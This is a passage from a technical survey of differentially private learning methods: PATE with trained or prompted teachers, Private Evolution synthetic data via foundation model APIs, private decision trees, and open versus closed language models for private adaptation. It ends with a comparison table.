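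PATE's main weakness is that it needs a lot of data. With 250 teachers, MNIST's 60,000 training images leave only 240 for each, which is enough for digits but not for most harder tasks. The trainer also needs public examples that resemble the private ones, and every label uses some of the privacy budget.

The teachers can also be copies of a closed language model with different private examples in their prompts. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3 and reached 92.7% accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 0.147, compared with 95.2% without privacy. The student is a prompt containing a public example with its privately chosen label. This protects the private examples from people who use the student, but the model's provider receives them in the teachers' prompts.

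### Private Evolution: private data vote on synthetic examples

Private Evolution produces a synthetic dataset without training any model. Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*. It works in rounds:

1. Ask a generator, such as an image API, for a set of random samples.
2. Let each private example vote for the synthetic sample most similar to it, using an embedding model that runs on the trainer's own computer.
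3. Add noise to the vote counts and set small counts to zero.
4. Draw samples in proportion to the remaining votes, ask the API for variations of them, and return to step 2.

Each private example casts one vote per round, so adding or removing it changes one count by 1. If a sample has 300 votes, noise with a standard deviation of 10 hides any single vote but barely affects the sample's chance of being selected. The API receives only synthetic samples, and the selection among them is already private, so the privacy guarantee also holds against the API provider.

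With CIFAR-10 as the private data and a generator trained on ImageNet, a public image collection, the synthetic images had an FID of at most 7.9 at ε = 0.67. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from the real ones, so lower is better. The best earlier method needed ε = 32 for similar quality.

The main weakness is that the method can only use private data to select from what the generator already produces. If a hospital's scans look unlike anything the generator produces, every vote goes to a poor match, and the variations may never come close to the real scans. Small datasets are also difficult, because a few hundred votes spread over many samples are too few to stand out from the noise.

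### Private decision trees

Training a decision tree doesn't require gradients. A private version chooses each split with the exponential mechanism and adds noise to the counts in the leaves. Every record is in exactly one node at each level, so choosing all the splits on a level uses no more of the privacy budget than choosing one, but the privacy loss adds up across levels.

Suppose the trainer divides ε = 1 equally among the ten levels of a tree and its leaf counts, so that each gets about 0.09. In the earlier example with two possible splits, the trainer then picks the better one only 61% of the time instead of 99.3%. The trainer can instead choose the splits at random, without looking at the data, and use the whole privacy budget for the leaf counts. Random splits are less informative, so trainers usually combine many such trees.

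Friedman and Schuster (2010), in *Data Mining with Differential Privacy*, improved the design of a simple private tree algorithm so that it needed only about a tenth as many training records to reach the same accuracy with the same privacy. The main weakness of private trees is that deep ones have few records in each leaf. With 10,000 patients, a ten-level tree has an average of only ten in each of its 1,024 leaves, too few for accurate counts under strong noise. Trees also suit tables of measurements much better than images or text.

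### Open and closed language models

In practice, language model trainers often choose between training an open model with DP-SGD and adapting a stronger closed one through its API. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations and Outperform their Closed Alternatives* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compares four private methods for closed models, including the prompted version of PATE, with three gradient-based methods for open models run on the trainer's own hardware.

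All four closed methods reveal users' later questions to the provider. Three also reveal much of the private training data, and the fourth avoids this only by preparing the prompt with an open model run locally. The closed methods were less accurate than the gradient-based ones and cost more to train and use.

The finding about accuracy and cost depends on the models and prices of the time, and a much stronger closed model could reverse it for some tasks. Neither a better model nor a smaller ε would change the finding about the provider. Private Evolution shows that an API method can keep the training data local, but the provider of a closed model still sees the questions users ask it. An organisation that can't share its data with the provider therefore has good reason to accept a weaker open model.

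### The methods side by side

The scores come from different tasks and shouldn't be ranked against each other, except for the first two rows, which share a task, a model and an ε. Every row's guarantee covers single private examples, and the third column lists who it doesn't cover or what else it leaves exposed.

| Method | Access needed | What is protected, and from whom | Compute | Reported result |
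|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Weights and per-example gradients or their norms | Training examples, from anyone who sees the model | Forward and backward passes, large batches | 82.1 F1 on SQuAD, OPT-13B with LoRA, ε = 1 |
| DP-ZO | Weights and per-example losses | Same as DP-SGD | Two forward passes per example, often many more steps | 82.3 F1 on SQuAD, OPT-13B with LoRA, ε = 1 |
| PAZO-M | As for DP-ZO, plus gradients on public data | Private examples only; public data have no protection | Forward passes on private data, one backward pass on a public batch | 71.3% on CIFAR-10, ε = 1 |
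| Noise on final parameters | Finished parameters and a proven sensitivity bound | Same as DP-SGD | Ordinary training | No useful bound for deep networks |
| PATE | Teachers' outputs and public unlabelled data | Training examples, from anyone who sees the student | Hundreds of teachers and one student | 98.0% on MNIST, ε = 2.04 |
| PATE with prompts | Text API and public unlabelled data | Training examples, from users but not from the provider | Many API calls per label, no training | 92.7% on SST-2, ε = 0.147 |
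| Private Evolution | Generation API and a local embedding model | Training examples, from users and from the provider | Repeated API calls, no training | FID of 7.9 or better on CIFAR-10, ε = 0.67 |
| Private decision trees | The data only; no existing model | Training records, from anyone who sees the tree | Counting records, little computation | Same accuracy as a simple private tree with a tenth of the records |
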